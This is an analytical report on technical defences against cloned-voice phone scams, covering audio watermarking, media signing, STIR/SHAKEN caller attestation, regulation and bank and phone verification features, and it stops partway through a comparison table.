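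A criminal who plays a prepared clip into a handset can damage its watermark without trying, because the sound passes through a loudspeaker and a microphone. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarking schemes this way, using a laptop's speaker and microphone. At half a metre, only the WavMark and Timbre messages survived. The other schemes, including AudioSeal, returned nearly random bits. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most schemes got fewer than 60% of their bits right, when guessing would give 50%. The tests used only five clips per scheme, and a detector may still detect a watermark whose message is unreadable. A handset would also usually be closer to the speaker than the microphone was in these tests.

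Someone who tries to remove a watermark needs little skill. Wen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about how the watermark worked. Shifting the pitch left fewer than 60% of the watermark's bits correct in every scheme, while an automatic measure of sound quality stayed high. After the marked speech passed through voice-conversion software, the bits recovered were no more accurate than guesses in the seven schemes they tried. Conversion reduced sound quality somewhat, but a telephone line would hide part of the loss, and a criminal who clones voices may well have the software already.

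### When the detector finds nothing

Using a generator that adds no mark is easier still. Some open-source generators add one, and Resemble AI's Chatterbox marks every clip, according to *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026). But a user with the source code can delete that step. Paid services may also leave their output unmarked. King calls watermarking a mature technology but finds it hard to know how widely speech products use it.

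This makes the evidence lopsided. Suppose a suspicious call has a 10% chance of being synthetic, and one in five of the clones that criminals use arrives with a readable mark. (The one in five is invented, and probably generous.) If the detector finds no mark, the chance that the voice is synthetic falls only from 10% to about 8%:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

If the detector does find a watermark, the chance rises to 69%, assuming the 1% false-alarm rate in Juvela's test. If the watermark also carries a particular 16-bit message, the chance rises above 99.9%, assuming that unmarked speech yields random bits, which would match the message once in 65,536 tries.

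Even a correctly detected watermark does not quite prove that a recording is fake, because anyone who has the marking program can mark a real recording and then dismiss it as fake. *The Watermark Shortcut* describes a related problem for detectors that need no watermark. If many of the fakes in their training data are marked, they learn to treat the mark as a sign of fakery. Removing the mark then helps a fake pass, and adding it to a real recording gets that recording flagged.

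### Signing a recording and its history

The main standard for signed media, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), covers audio as well as pictures and video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its editing history and any use of AI.

To sign a recording, a recorder or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short string of digits that almost certainly changes if the file does. It puts the hash in a manifest with other statements about the file, signs the manifest and attaches it to the file. A program that edits the file later can add its own signed entry. The listener's software checks the signatures and certificates, then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

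According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard makes only two security claims: that software can detect tampering with the manifest, and that it can detect changes to the file outside certain excluded parts. A valid signature does not make the manifest's statements true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that the manifest's value therefore depends on how far the listener trusts the signer.

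Signatures and watermarks have nearly opposite weaknesses. A C2PA signature is hard to forge, but anyone can delete the manifest. Re-encoding the file and most ways of uploading it also strip the manifest, and a copy recorded from a loudspeaker has none. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes combining the two methods for pictures, using a watermark that carries just enough information to find the lost manifest in a remote database.

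In *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) embed the complete signature in the sound. They signed 1,905 ten-second clips, and between 98.3% and 99.8% still verified after compression to 128 kbps, resampling, filtering or trimming. Their software accepted no unsigned clips and no clips checked against the wrong key. By default, though, the signature covers only an embedded message, not the speech, so a forger could move it to another recording. An optional mode also ties the signature to the sound.

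The method is still suited to files, not phone calls, because it needs at least four seconds of audio and a codec running at about 96 or 128 kbps or more, several times the bitrate of a normal mobile call. In a further test, all 72 simulated emergency calls passed verification, but Yang and colleagues had put these telephone-quality recordings through the same treatments as the other clips, not through a telephone codec. They also exclude loudspeaker replay from the method's scope because they regard the copy as a new recording.

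An ordinary telephone call has no file to attach a manifest to. The network delivers sound and the caller's number, and the number has a separate signing system. If a criminal plays a clip into the call, any manifest the clip has stays on the criminal's computer. The sound can carry little data in place of a manifest. At the 25 bits per second that Rabhi and colleagues achieved, the 512-bit signature that Yang and colleagues use would take more than 20 seconds to send, even without error correction.

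A listener can't infer anything from a missing signature as long as honest calls also lack one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing C2PA signature can count as a warning only if people sign everything, synthetic or not. A broadcaster can sign nearly everything in its own archive, but a family can't expect every honest call to be signed, because a daughter may have to call from a stranger's phone.

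### Certifying speech at the microphone

OriginStory was an attempt to certify human speech as the person speaks. It was among the winners of the FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge in 2024, which offered $35,000 in prizes. The FTC's *The Challenge* describes a plan to measure signals from the speaker's throat and mouth along with the sound, and to embed the resulting certificate in the audio as a watermark or signature. The plan relied on sensors already present in many devices, but Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest to tell real voices from deepfake audio* (2024) reports that newer iPhones and Android phones did not have them.

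The project has since become a laboratory prototype with a microphone and a radar sensor, which measures the movements of speech, the vibration of the vocal folds, heartbeat and breathing. In Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, co-inventor Visar Berisha describes strong results under controlled conditions but gives no error rates. The team developed its methods using data from about 100 people. The first units are separate devices for video-conferencing services such as Zoom, and the team is still trying to make the system smaller and get it to run in real time.

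In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attempt something similar with unmodified phones. The caller's phone emits tones at 20 kHz and above, too high for most people to hear, and records their reflections from the caller's moving mouth and jaw. It turns these movements into a watermark, which it adds to the outgoing speech. The other phone checks that the watermark is present and matches the words. Both people therefore need the app, and the experiments used internet calls.

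In tests with 22 speakers reading scripted sentences, the system recognised 93% of genuine speech and accepted only 1% of recorded or synthetic speech that came without mouth movements. When Hao and colleagues paired the false speech with the movements of another person saying the same sentence, the system accepted 37% of the recordings and 30% of the synthetic clips. A criminal who mouthed along with a clone would thus have a fair chance of being accepted, and one who spoke through live voice conversion might too. The fastest converter Hao and colleagues timed needed only 36 milliseconds, although they argue that conversion takes long enough to put the voice out of step with the mouth.

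Compression made a large difference here too. In a separate test, the system recognised 98% of genuine speech and wrongly accepted 19% of non-genuine speech, both with no codec and with G.711, the usual landline codec. With Opus at 48 kbps, it recognised 8% of genuine speech and wrongly accepted 50% of non-genuine speech, so it was more likely to accept non-genuine speech than genuine speech.

Both projects aim to prove that a living person is speaking, but not which person. A scammer who calls in his own voice and claims to work in a hospital's accounts office would pass.

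### Why mark at all, and who must

Supporters of watermarking think it can be useful even if it doesn't stop every clone. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) discusses it among measures that act before harmful audio reaches anyone. If the main commercial services marked all their audio, criminals would have to remove the marks or find, install and run other software, and some would not bother. It also makes sense to start with these services because Müller and Choong's players found fakes from these services especially hard to spot. But once a criminal group has set up a free tool, it can keep making unmarked clones.

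The case that watermarks can help investigators is stronger. Investigators have time to try each company's detector, and a watermark that carries a message could lead them to the account that made the clip. AudioSeal's message has only 65,536 possible values, too few to give every customer of a large service a separate number, but other schemes carry more. The scheme in *MARC* (2026) recovered at least 96% of its message bits after MP3 compression to 32 kbps, and a suitable error-correcting code could repair the remaining errors. Investigators need a recording, though. A bank that records its calls would have one, as would someone who received a voicemail, but most people who answer a frightening call would not.

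Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Audio already in circulation before August 2026 needs no mark. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has issued guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub. China has a national standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025,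 which *VocBulwark* (2026) cites.

The EU's marking duty applies to companies that provide AI generators. It does not require telephone companies or phone makers to check for the marks, so a cloned voice can carry the required watermark and still reach the person called without any warning.

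## Caller ID attestation in the telephone network

Telephone companies use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to vouch for and check a caller's number without analysing the voice. STIR stands for Secure Telephone Identity Revisited, and SHAKEN is the specification that companies follow in applying it. The company that sends a call signs the number to vouch for it, and the company that receives the call checks who signed and whether anyone has altered the number on the way.

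### Signing and checking one call

Suppose that Emma, a student in Ohio, rings her grandmother in Florida from her own mobile phone. Before passing on the call, Emma's telephone company has to choose an attestation level, its statement of how well it knows the caller and her right to the number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telephone companies, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) gives the conditions for each level:

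- Level A (full): the company put the call onto the internet-based telephone network, can identify the customer, and has verified that the customer is entitled to the number.
- Level B (partial): the company put the call onto the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the customer's link to the number.
- Level C (gateway): the company does not meet the conditions for A or B, typically because it is passing on a call from abroad and has no relationship with the caller.

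Emma's company assigned her the number and bills her for it, so it chooses level A. An honest call can get a lower level. A clinic may get its main number from one telephone company and place its calls through another, which knows the clinic but did not assign the number. The clinic can legally display its main number, but the second company may be able to justify only level B.

The company then creates a small block of data called a PASSporT. It contains Emma's number, her grandmother's number, the time and the attestation level. The company signs this data with its private key, then adds the signed PASSporT and the web address of its certificate to the message that sets up the call.

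The grandmother's telephone company fetches the certificate, confirms that a recognised authority issued it, and uses its public key to check the signature. The company also compares the signed numbers with those on the call and usually rejects a PASSporT more than about a minute old, so a criminal cannot reuse Emma's PASSporT the next day or for a call to somebody else.

The company signs the PASSporT but does not encrypt it, so the FCC's description of this process as encrypting the information and then decrypting it with a public key is misleading. Any company that handles the call can read the PASSporT's contents, and the signature does not keep the conversation private.

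The grandmother's phone company still decides how to handle a call that passes the check. It can feed the result into the software it uses to block calls or label them as likely spam, and it may show a tick or the word "verified" on her screen.

### Who may sign

Telephone companies need a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the conditions for getting one, and the company iconectiv administers them. Iconectiv gives each eligible telephone company a credential, which the telephone company shows to a certification authority to obtain certificates. The certificates expire, so the telephone company has to show its credential again periodically.

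The credential is fairly easy to get. A telephone company needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code, and an entry in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where companies describe what they do to keep illegal calls off their networks. The FCC concedes that these conditions do not test whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

Companies seldom lose the credential for bad signing. The Governance Authority told FCC staff that it had never permanently revoked one on its own initiative, except when a company failed to pay fees or report revenue. It has revoked credentials after FCC enforcement action, and some companies corrected their signing after complaints. As far as the FCC knows, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a certification authority.

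This depends heavily on the honesty of companies that earn money from the calls they are supposed to vet. Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, called this a fundamental conflict of interest in its comments to the FCC.

### Lost signatures and undeserved ones

STIR/SHAKEN works only where the network uses internet protocols. Older equipment cannot carry a PASSporT, so a call that crosses an older link loses it, even if the call later returns to a modern network. Traditional switched lines made up only about 18 million of the 471 million retail voice connections in the United States in June 2024, under 4%, but a call between two modern mobile phones can still cross an older link between their carriers.

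Calls from abroad usually arrive without a signature that the American system recognises. The gateway provider, the company that brings such a call into the country, can sign it at level C. This signature helps investigators find where the call entered, but it gives the receiving company no reason to trust the number.

Criminals can also make a foreign call look domestic with a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards. The box receives calls over the internet and places each one as an ordinary mobile call from one of its cards. The mobile company sees a call from its own subscriber, on a number it assigned, so it may sign the call at level A. The recipient's phone displays the SIM card's real number, so the caller ID is not spoofed.

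The FCC worries most about over-attestation, in which a company signs a call at a higher level than its knowledge justifies. In one well-known case, Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that carried a fake message in the cloned voice of then-President Joe Biden. The FCC found that Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer had a verified link to the numbers. The signatures would have passed every technical check even though Lingo's statement about the number was false.

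Some of this trouble comes from the standard, which lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, with little more than its reputation at stake. A company may also know too little to decide well. Its customer may have obtained the number elsewhere, as the clinic did, or may be a reseller whose own customers the signing company doesn't know. If the company chooses a low level to be safe, it can harm honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that telephone companies might block its users' calls or mark them as spam if they arrived at level C.

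The FCC first names a lack of specific rules as the primary cause of over-attestation, but soon afterwards names dishonest companies as the main driver. The difference matters because clearer rules help confused companies but not those paid to ignore abuse. The call-tracing company ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal or unlawful calls it analysed. Confusion would probably be spread across more carriers, so the finding favours dishonesty as the explanation. It also suggests that expelling a few companies could help a lot, provided they could not return under new names.

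### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) draws on calls received by hundreds of telephone companies that use its signing and robocall-prevention software. By its count, 54.8% of the calls arrived signed, the highest share it has recorded. The three levels in the table below add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference.

The middle columns are TransNexus's figures. The last column multiplies them together to estimate how robocalls with a reported level divide among the three.

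| Level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls at this level | Share of robocalls at the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 45% |

Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for telephone companies, reported that 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. Large carriers are more likely to have modern direct links with each other, while a small company's calls may pass through several intermediaries and at least one old link.

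TransNexus's 54.8% lies between those figures, which makes sense if its customers include many smaller companies that receive calls from carriers of every size. Its sample also leaves out calls that begin and end on the same company's network. None of these percentages is therefore the signing rate for the whole country. A missing signature on Emma's call would be unusual if she and her grandmother both use large carriers, but normal if they both use small rural companies.

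### How much level A is worth

By the table's arithmetic, about 39% of the robocalls carry level A, compared with about 72% of the other calls at the three levels. Level A therefore cuts the odds that a call is a robocall roughly in half:

P(A, given a robocall) / P(A, given any other call) ≈ 0.39 / 0.72 ≈ 0.54

The same calculation for level C gives about 2.8, so a C nearly triples the odds. Both levels carry some information, but not nearly enough to accept or block a call without other evidence.

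Robocalls are also an imperfect stand-in for cloned-voice fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) defines them as automatically dialled calls that play a prerecorded or artificial voice. Under this definition, a criminal who calls one person and talks to her himself is not making a robocall, even if he plays a cloned clip during the call.

Other counts make level A look worse. Numeracle told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carried it, and that among the companies that sign the most robocalls, 93.4% of robocall traffic was signed at level A. In TransNexus's August figures, the ten companies with the highest percentage of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of all the calls they signed. Companies that make their living from bad traffic have a strong incentive to sign it at level A.

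The American Bankers Association and its partners came closer to testing attestation against the spoofing it is meant to prevent. They examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had received level A or B. Every A was false, since the callers had no right to the numbers, but a B could be correct if the phone company knew its customer and had not verified the number. The published figure combines the two levels, so it does not show how often phone companies falsely vouched for a number. The banks also have some interest in a result that makes attestation look weak.

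TNS offers a cleaner test because it looked at calls from invalid numbers, which no caller can have a right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to around 8% of their calls from such numbers, while carriers outside the top tier gave it to 57%. A level A rating therefore deserves more trust from some carriers than from others. The certificate identifies the signer, so blocking software can take the signer's record into account, but the tick on the grandmother's screen doesn't show her who awarded it.

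### Two calls in Emma's voice

Suppose a criminal abroad has cloned Emma's voice and wants to steal her grandmother's savings. He can spoof Emma's number or rent one of his own.

If he spoofs Emma's number, her grandmother's phone matches it to a saved contact and displays Emma's name. The network has a chance to detect the spoofing. A gateway provider that brings the call into the country should sign it at level C, and an American company that deals with him directly should sign it no higher than level B. But a careless or corrupt company may sign it at level A, and an old network link may remove the signature.

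Even a C attestation may not stop the call, because if Emma really were in Mexico, her own call home could also come through a gateway and receive a C. Blocking software also looks for suspicious patterns, such as one number calling thousands of strangers, but a single call from a student's number doesn't fit such a pattern.

Better coverage would make a missing A more telling. Let s be the share of genuine calls that arrive at level A and a the share of spoofed calls that do. When a call arrives without an A, the odds that its number is spoofed change by a factor of

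(1 − a) / (1 − s)

If a third of genuine calls arrive at level A, about the share in TransNexus's sample, and no spoofed calls do, the factor is only 1.5. It would be 6.7 if 85% of genuine calls arrived at level A, but that assumption is generous even for the largest carriers, since TNS's 85% counts signatures at every level. If companies gave level A to a third of both genuine and spoofed calls, the factor would be 1, and a missing A would carry no information. Companies therefore need to both sign more calls and end false attestation.

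The criminal can avoid all this by renting a number from an internet telephone company. The company gives him the number, checks whatever identification he offers and connects the call. If it can identify him, it meets all three conditions for level A, and the standard doesn't require it to ask why he wants the number. The grandmother sees an unfamiliar number, possibly with a tick beside it. Using the cloned voice, the criminal says that Emma's phone broke in the accident and that she has borrowed a nurse's.

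In this case the system has worked as designed, because the caller has a right to the number, even though he is not Emma. Perfect attestation would not have exposed the kidnapping call to Del Mastro either.

The FCC has asked whether stricter conditions for level A would justify a ban on blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam. Such a ban would spare honest callers some unfair labels. It would also protect criminals who call from rented numbers, unless it made an exception for calls that look suspicious for other reasons.

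Attestation still makes his call less convincing. Without Emma's number, he can't make her name appear on the screen, and a familiar number can help persuade a frightened listener to believe the voice. The loss is greater for someone posing as a bank, who depends more on the display. Telephone companies don't need signatures to protect numbers that a bank uses only to receive calls, because they can block every outgoing call that displays one of those numbers.

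### Signed names

In the traditional American system, the recipient's phone company looks up the caller's number in a database and displays the name registered there. A criminal who spoofs a bank's number can therefore get the bank's name displayed too.

Rich Call Data, an extension of the PASSporT, moves the job of supplying the caller's name to the sending company, which can also add a logo or a reason for the call. The company's signature covers all of these. A customer might see the bank's name, its logo and the words "suspicious card payment" before answering. If anyone changes the name along the way, the signature check fails.

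The name is still only as reliable as the company that checked it. ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, warned the FCC that dishonest companies might ignore false identity information or even agree to include it. A signed bank logo on a fraudulent call would probably deceive more people than a number alone does. TNS argued on similar grounds that the FCC should fix level A before it requires names based on a call's attestation level.

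Businesses would benefit most from signed names, since they call many people who have not saved their numbers. Emma's name already appears on her grandmother's phone because it is in the contact list. A verified name might even confuse a family, because a student's mobile account is often in a parent's name. Banks can also confirm a call in their own app, which does not depend on telephone companies vetting each other's customers.

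### What the FCC has proposed and what it has adopted

American telephone companies already have to use STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks, with some exemptions. The original deadline was 30 June 2021. They may hire another firm to do the technical work, but they must choose the attestation level themselves and sign calls with their own certificate. Existing rules also require them to know their customers and take reasonable steps to keep other companies from sending them large volumes of illegal calls, but mostly let each company choose how.

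The FCC has spent the past year proposing stricter versions.

| Date | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Verified caller names | Proposal |
| February 2026 (publication) | Internet telephone companies' direct access to numbers | Rule |
| March 2026 | Certification for companies that get numbers indirectly | Proposal |
| April 2026 | Checks on customers' identity | Proposal |
| May 2026 | Attestation levels and checks on other telephone companies | Proposal |
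| July 2026 | Robocall Mitigation Database | Proposal |
| November 2026 | Security conditions for direct access to numbers | Order adopted |

The October 2025 proposal would require a telephone company that shows its customer that a call has level A attestation to also show verified information about the caller's identity. A company could apparently comply by showing neither, so not every call would carry a verified name. In that case, the grandmother would lose a tick that told her little and still not see who was calling.

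In April 2026 the FCC asked what identification telephone companies should require from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify, keep and recheck it. A company that knew who was renting a number might refuse a criminal, or at least be able to identify him to the police, though he might still get through with a stolen identity.

The May 2026 proposals go furthest on attestation. They would write the three levels into the FCC's own rules and specify two ways for a company to establish that its customer is entitled to a number. Either the company assigned the number itself, or it relies on a delegate certificate, which the company that assigned the number issues to show that somebody else may use it. A reseller that got its numbers from one company could show such a certificate to another company that carries its calls, which would no longer have to take the reseller's word. Resellers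 that serve callers directly would also have to choose the attestation level, since they are the ones who know the caller.

Under the same proposals, telephone companies would have to investigate any company that sends them calls, including its owners, physical address and regulatory history. The Governance Authority would apply similar checks before granting credentials, and would have to look for misuse instead of waiting for formal complaints. The FCC suggests ten business days for reviewing evidence against a company, but acknowledges that a dishonest company can send many calls in a short time.

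Two further changes would require companies to refuse internet-based calls that arrive unsigned, and intermediaries to sign the unsigned calls they receive from older links. This could raise the coverage figures a great deal without making numbers much more trustworthy, because an intermediary did not originate the call and can give it only level C. More useful measures are the share of genuine calls that get level A and the share of spoofed calls that wrongly get it.

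The FCC proposes that the rules on checking other companies take effect no sooner than 12 months after it publishes a final order. If it published one in January 2027, the rules would take effect in January 2028 at the earliest.

The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (FCC 26-49, July 2026) still describes the April and May measures as proposals and adds new ones. Telephone companies may accept calls directly only from companies listed in the database, so removal can cut a company off from the American network. The database held more than 11,000 filings in July. The FCC proposes to require more information from filers, audit them, and make it harder for removed companies to return.

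The rules the FCC has adopted in the past year concern access to telephone numbers. Its *Numbering Policies for Modern Communications* (2026) sets conditions for internet telephone companies that get numbers directly. On 19 November 2026 the FCC adopted an order that adds new national-security certifications to these conditions, both for companies that already have direct access and for new applicants, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. The order also bars China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, as Mack (2026) reports in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

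The checks described in EconoTimes' *FCC Weighs New Security Checks for Direct U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026) are limited to direct access, which lets an internet telephone company get numbers from the national administrators without going through another carrier. The man with Emma's cloned voice needs only one number, and he can rent it from a company that has passed every security check, or from that company's reseller. In March the FCC (2026) proposed to extend certification and disclosure requirements to all companies that receive numbers, directly or indirectly. That would cover the resellers but not the criminal, who is only a customer.

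### Britain, France and Canada

Canada has followed the American approach most closely. Its regulator has required STIR/SHAKEN for internet-based calls since November 2021, and a Canadian body governs the system. Canada has had the same difficulty with older network links.

France also uses signatures but attaches firmer consequences to them. Since October 2024, French telephone companies have had to cut off calls that display a French landline number and fail authentication. Mobile numbers are harder to police because French customers also call home when they travel abroad. Since January 2026, companies have had to hide the number on a call from abroad if it shows a French mobile number that they cannot authenticate. The call still gets through, but the screen no longer shows a familiar name, whether the caller is a spoofer or an honest traveller whose call failed the check.

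Britain decided in 2024 not to introduce a call-signing system for the time being. Its regulator, Ofcom, has relied on telephone companies to block calls from abroad that display British landline numbers, with exceptions for legitimate uses. In November 2025 the main mobile networks promised that within a year they would stop foreign callers from spoofing British numbers. To do that for mobile numbers, a company has to find out whether the customer's phone is abroad. If the phone is connected to a mast in Leeds, a call from overseas that displays its number is spoofed, even if the call was signed. The check works without the cooperation of the company that sent the call, but it cannot detect a criminal who spoofs the number from inside Britain or rents a British number.

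## Verifying a caller through an app or device

Two telephones can also check each other without relying on a telephone company's signature. In the research designs, the caller's device holds a secret key and the other device checks that it has the key. Banks and telephone makers mostly use a simpler method and look up whether the supposed caller is making a call at all. Neither method analyses the voice, so a better clone does not weaken either one.

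### AuthLoop, AuthentiCall and CallShield

Researchers at the University of Florida built two early designs. The first, *AuthLoop* (Reaves, Blue and Traynor, 2016), sends all its data over the call's audio. It verifies a bank in the same way that a browser verifies the bank's website. The bank holds a private key and a certificate for the matching public key, and the customer's phone checks the certificate and tests whether the bank has the private key. AuthLoop does not verify the customer's identity to the bank.

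Telephone codecs are built for speech and garble many other sounds, so *AuthLoop* describes a modem whose signals survive them. A later patent on the method, *Practical end-to-end cryptographic authentication for telephony over voice channels* (2022), covers codecs for landline, mobile and internet calls. In the *AuthLoop* experiments, the authentication exchange took about nine seconds, which is a long wait for someone who has already answered but much shorter than the 97 or so seconds needed by an unadapted version of the web's protocol.

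The second design, *AuthentiCall* (Reaves, Blue and colleagues, 2017), sends the proof of identity over a data connection before anyone answers. Both people have to enrol. To do so, Emma's phone shows the AuthentiCall server that it controls her number and receives a certificate linking the number to her public key. When she rings her grandmother, the server alerts the grandmother's phone over the internet. Each phone then sends the other its number, its certificate, the time, a fresh random number and its half of a key exchange, all signed with its private key. Both phones use the two halves to compute the same secret key, which nobody can work out from reading the messages. They exchange codes derived from the key to confirm that they match, and then the voice call begins. These steps add between 1 and 1.41 seconds.

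The handshake alone would not stop somebody from inserting other speech into the call later. An ordinary hash of the sound would not help, because networks also alter the sound of legitimate calls. AuthentiCall instead computes a 512-bit digest of each second of speech, designed so that similar sounds give similar digests. Emma's phone sends its digests over the data connection, and her grandmother's phone compares them with digests of the sound it receives. Normal network processing changed 10–20% of the bits, while substituted speech changed 48% on average, close to the 50% expected of two unrelated digests. The system caught 99% of tampered audio, and Reaves and colleagues calculated that a typical user would see one false alarm in about six years.

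A matching digest shows that the sound came from Emma's phone, but the digest would also match if a thief played a cloned voice into that phone.

In 2026, *CallShield*, by Rabhi and colleagues, returned to the sound channel by hiding data in live speech. Emma and her grandmother would have to share a secret key beforehand. During the call, their phones exchange four hidden messages, and the caller's phone answers a challenge with a code computed from the key. The check succeeded in 99.2% of trials on clean audio and in over 95% under common distortions, and it never accepted a caller without the key. It needs no internet connection, but it takes 63 seconds on average, far longer than the supposed daughter spoke in the call to Del Mastro.

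All three designs need compatible software at both ends of the call. A research group cannot arrange that for the public, but banks and phone makers can, because their software is already on people's phones.

### A false bank call, checked in the app

A banking app already has a secure connection to the bank, so the bank can use it to confirm that a telephone call is genuine. The British digital bank Monzo did this in 2023 by linking its telephone system to its app, as its *Making it clear when we’re on a call with you* (2023) explains.

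Suppose a man calls Daniel, a Monzo customer, and claims to work in Monzo's fraud department. He says somebody is emptying Daniel's account and Daniel must move his savings to a "safe account" at once. While the man is still talking, Daniel opens the Monzo app, which checks the bank's own systems to see whether an employee is on the phone with him. No employee is, so the home screen displays a notice that he is not speaking to Monzo and should hang up. He can tap the notice to report the attempt.

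The man may claim that the status has a technical fault, or that his specialist team does not appear on it. Monzo warns customers about such excuses and tells them to hang up on anyone who offers one. If Daniel's phone is offline, the app shows that it cannot check the call, and Monzo advises him not to talk to anyone claiming to be from the bank until the app can check.

The app's call status doesn't depend on the caller's number or voice, so it would be the same if the man had spoofed Monzo's number, rented one of his own, or cloned a Monzo employee's voice. Monzo also calls customers only after arranging it in the app's chat, so Daniel could have known an unexpected call was fake without checking the status.

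The app's answer can be no more accurate than the bank's records. Ado-Tech's *Secure Call Verification*, a vendor's guide to building such a system, describes a call centre that reports every outgoing call to a server, which the app then checks. If one department failed to report its calls, customers would see warnings about genuine employees.

A status tied to the customer, rather than to the audio of a particular call, has a subtler weakness. A criminal could keep Daniel on one line and call Monzo on another, posing as Daniel. If Monzo accepted the criminal as Daniel, the app might confirm that an employee was on the phone. Monzo asks security questions before discussing an account, which should make this difficult, but the criminal could ask Daniel the same questions and relay his answers. AuthentiCall's digests would reveal the attack, because the speech Daniel heard would not match the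 speech leaving the bank.

In January, *Revolut Introduces a New Way for Customers to Check* (Bîzgă, 2026) described a similar feature introduced by Revolut, another digital bank. When a customer opens the app during a call, it detects the call and shows whether a Revolut agent is on the line. Revolut says this includes calls made through other apps. The timing is clever because a "safe account" scam usually ends with the victim opening the banking app to make the transfer. Even a customer who has never heard of the feature therefore sees the notice just before sending the money.

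A bank can also call customers inside its app. The call then arrives over the same connection the app uses to show the customer's balance, so an outsider cannot place one without breaking into the bank's systems or the customer's account. But a criminal can still ring the customer's ordinary number, so in-app calling protects people only if they know their bank never calls any other way.

### Checks made by the telephone

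In May 2026, Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* announced verified financial calls, starting with Revolut and the Brazilian banks Itaú and Nubank. The customer needs an Android phone with the bank's app installed and must have signed in to it at least once.

According to Google's developer documentation, *AbstractBankCallVerificationService*, the check starts when an incoming call displays a number that the bank has registered. Android passes the number to the bank's app, along with the final digits of the customer's own number if available. The app then checks whether the bank is really calling. If the app reports that it isn't, Android ends the call and notifies the customer. A bank can also list numbers it uses only to receive calls, and Android ends any incoming call that displays one.

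Google's documents are less clear about what happens when the bank's app does not respond. *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says the phone hangs up if the bank cannot confirm the call. But *CallVerificationEvent*, written for developers, distinguishes a call that Android ended on a negative verdict from a check that timed out. Some calls may therefore continue unverified when the connection is poor, so a customer should not take a call that stays connected as proof that the bank is calling.

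Google extended the idea to friends and relatives in June with a feature called fake call detection (Lynch, Kensinger and Schetrit, 2026, *How Android helps keep you safe from impersonation scams*). When Emma calls her grandmother, Emma's phone also sends an encrypted confirmation over the internet. If a call shows Emma's number but no confirmation arrives, the grandmother's phone queries Emma's. If Emma's phone replies that it is not making a call, the grandmother's phone displays a warning advising her to hang up. This resembles AuthentiCall's handshake, but Lynch and colleagues do not describe any check on the call's audio.

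The feature is on by default, but both people need Google's phone, contacts and messaging apps on Android 12 or later. Pixel phones received it first and Samsung phones will follow, according to SecurityBrief's *Google rolls out fake call detection on Android phones* (2026). Because both people need the feature, if half of all people had it and calls paired them at random, it could check only a quarter of calls (0.5 × 0.5). The share may be higher within families, who often buy the same kind of phone, but a grandmother with an Android phone gets no warning when someone impersonates Emma if Emma uses an iPhone. Checking a call from a bank requires only the customer's phone and a participating bank.

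### Comparing keys with a contact

Encrypted messaging apps face an older form of impersonation. Two phones can easily agree on a secret key over the internet, but someone in the middle could pose as each phone to the other and agree on a separate key with each.

One remedy is to compare the keys aloud. *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (Schürmann, Kabus and colleagues, 2017) explains how this works in ZRTP, a standard for encrypted internet calls since 2011. Both screens show a few characters or words, and the two people read them to each other. If an eavesdropper is in the middle, the two screens should show different words. This check relies on each person recognising the other's voice, so voice cloning weakens it. An eavesdropper with clones of both voices could read each person the words they expect.

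Bringing the phones together is safer, and is one of the options in *An Architecture for Security and Privacy in Mobile Communications*. Google (2025) announced Key Verifier, a tool intended to do this in Google Messages. According to Android Authority, two people scan a code from each other's screen or compare numbers. If Emma and her grandmother did this over Christmas and a criminal later moved Emma's number to his own phone, his phone would have a different key and the comparison would fail.

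Contact keys protect messages and calls inside the apps that use them. They do not protect ordinary telephone calls, but a grandmother who doubts such a call could message the person the caller claims to be, if she has already checked that person's key.

### Borrowed and stolen phones

The table shows how three of these systems would handle six calls, assuming the bank and the phones support the systems and have a working connection.

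| Call | Monzo's call status | Verified financial calls | Fake call detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor displays the bank's number | Warning, if the customer looks | Phone ends the call | No check |
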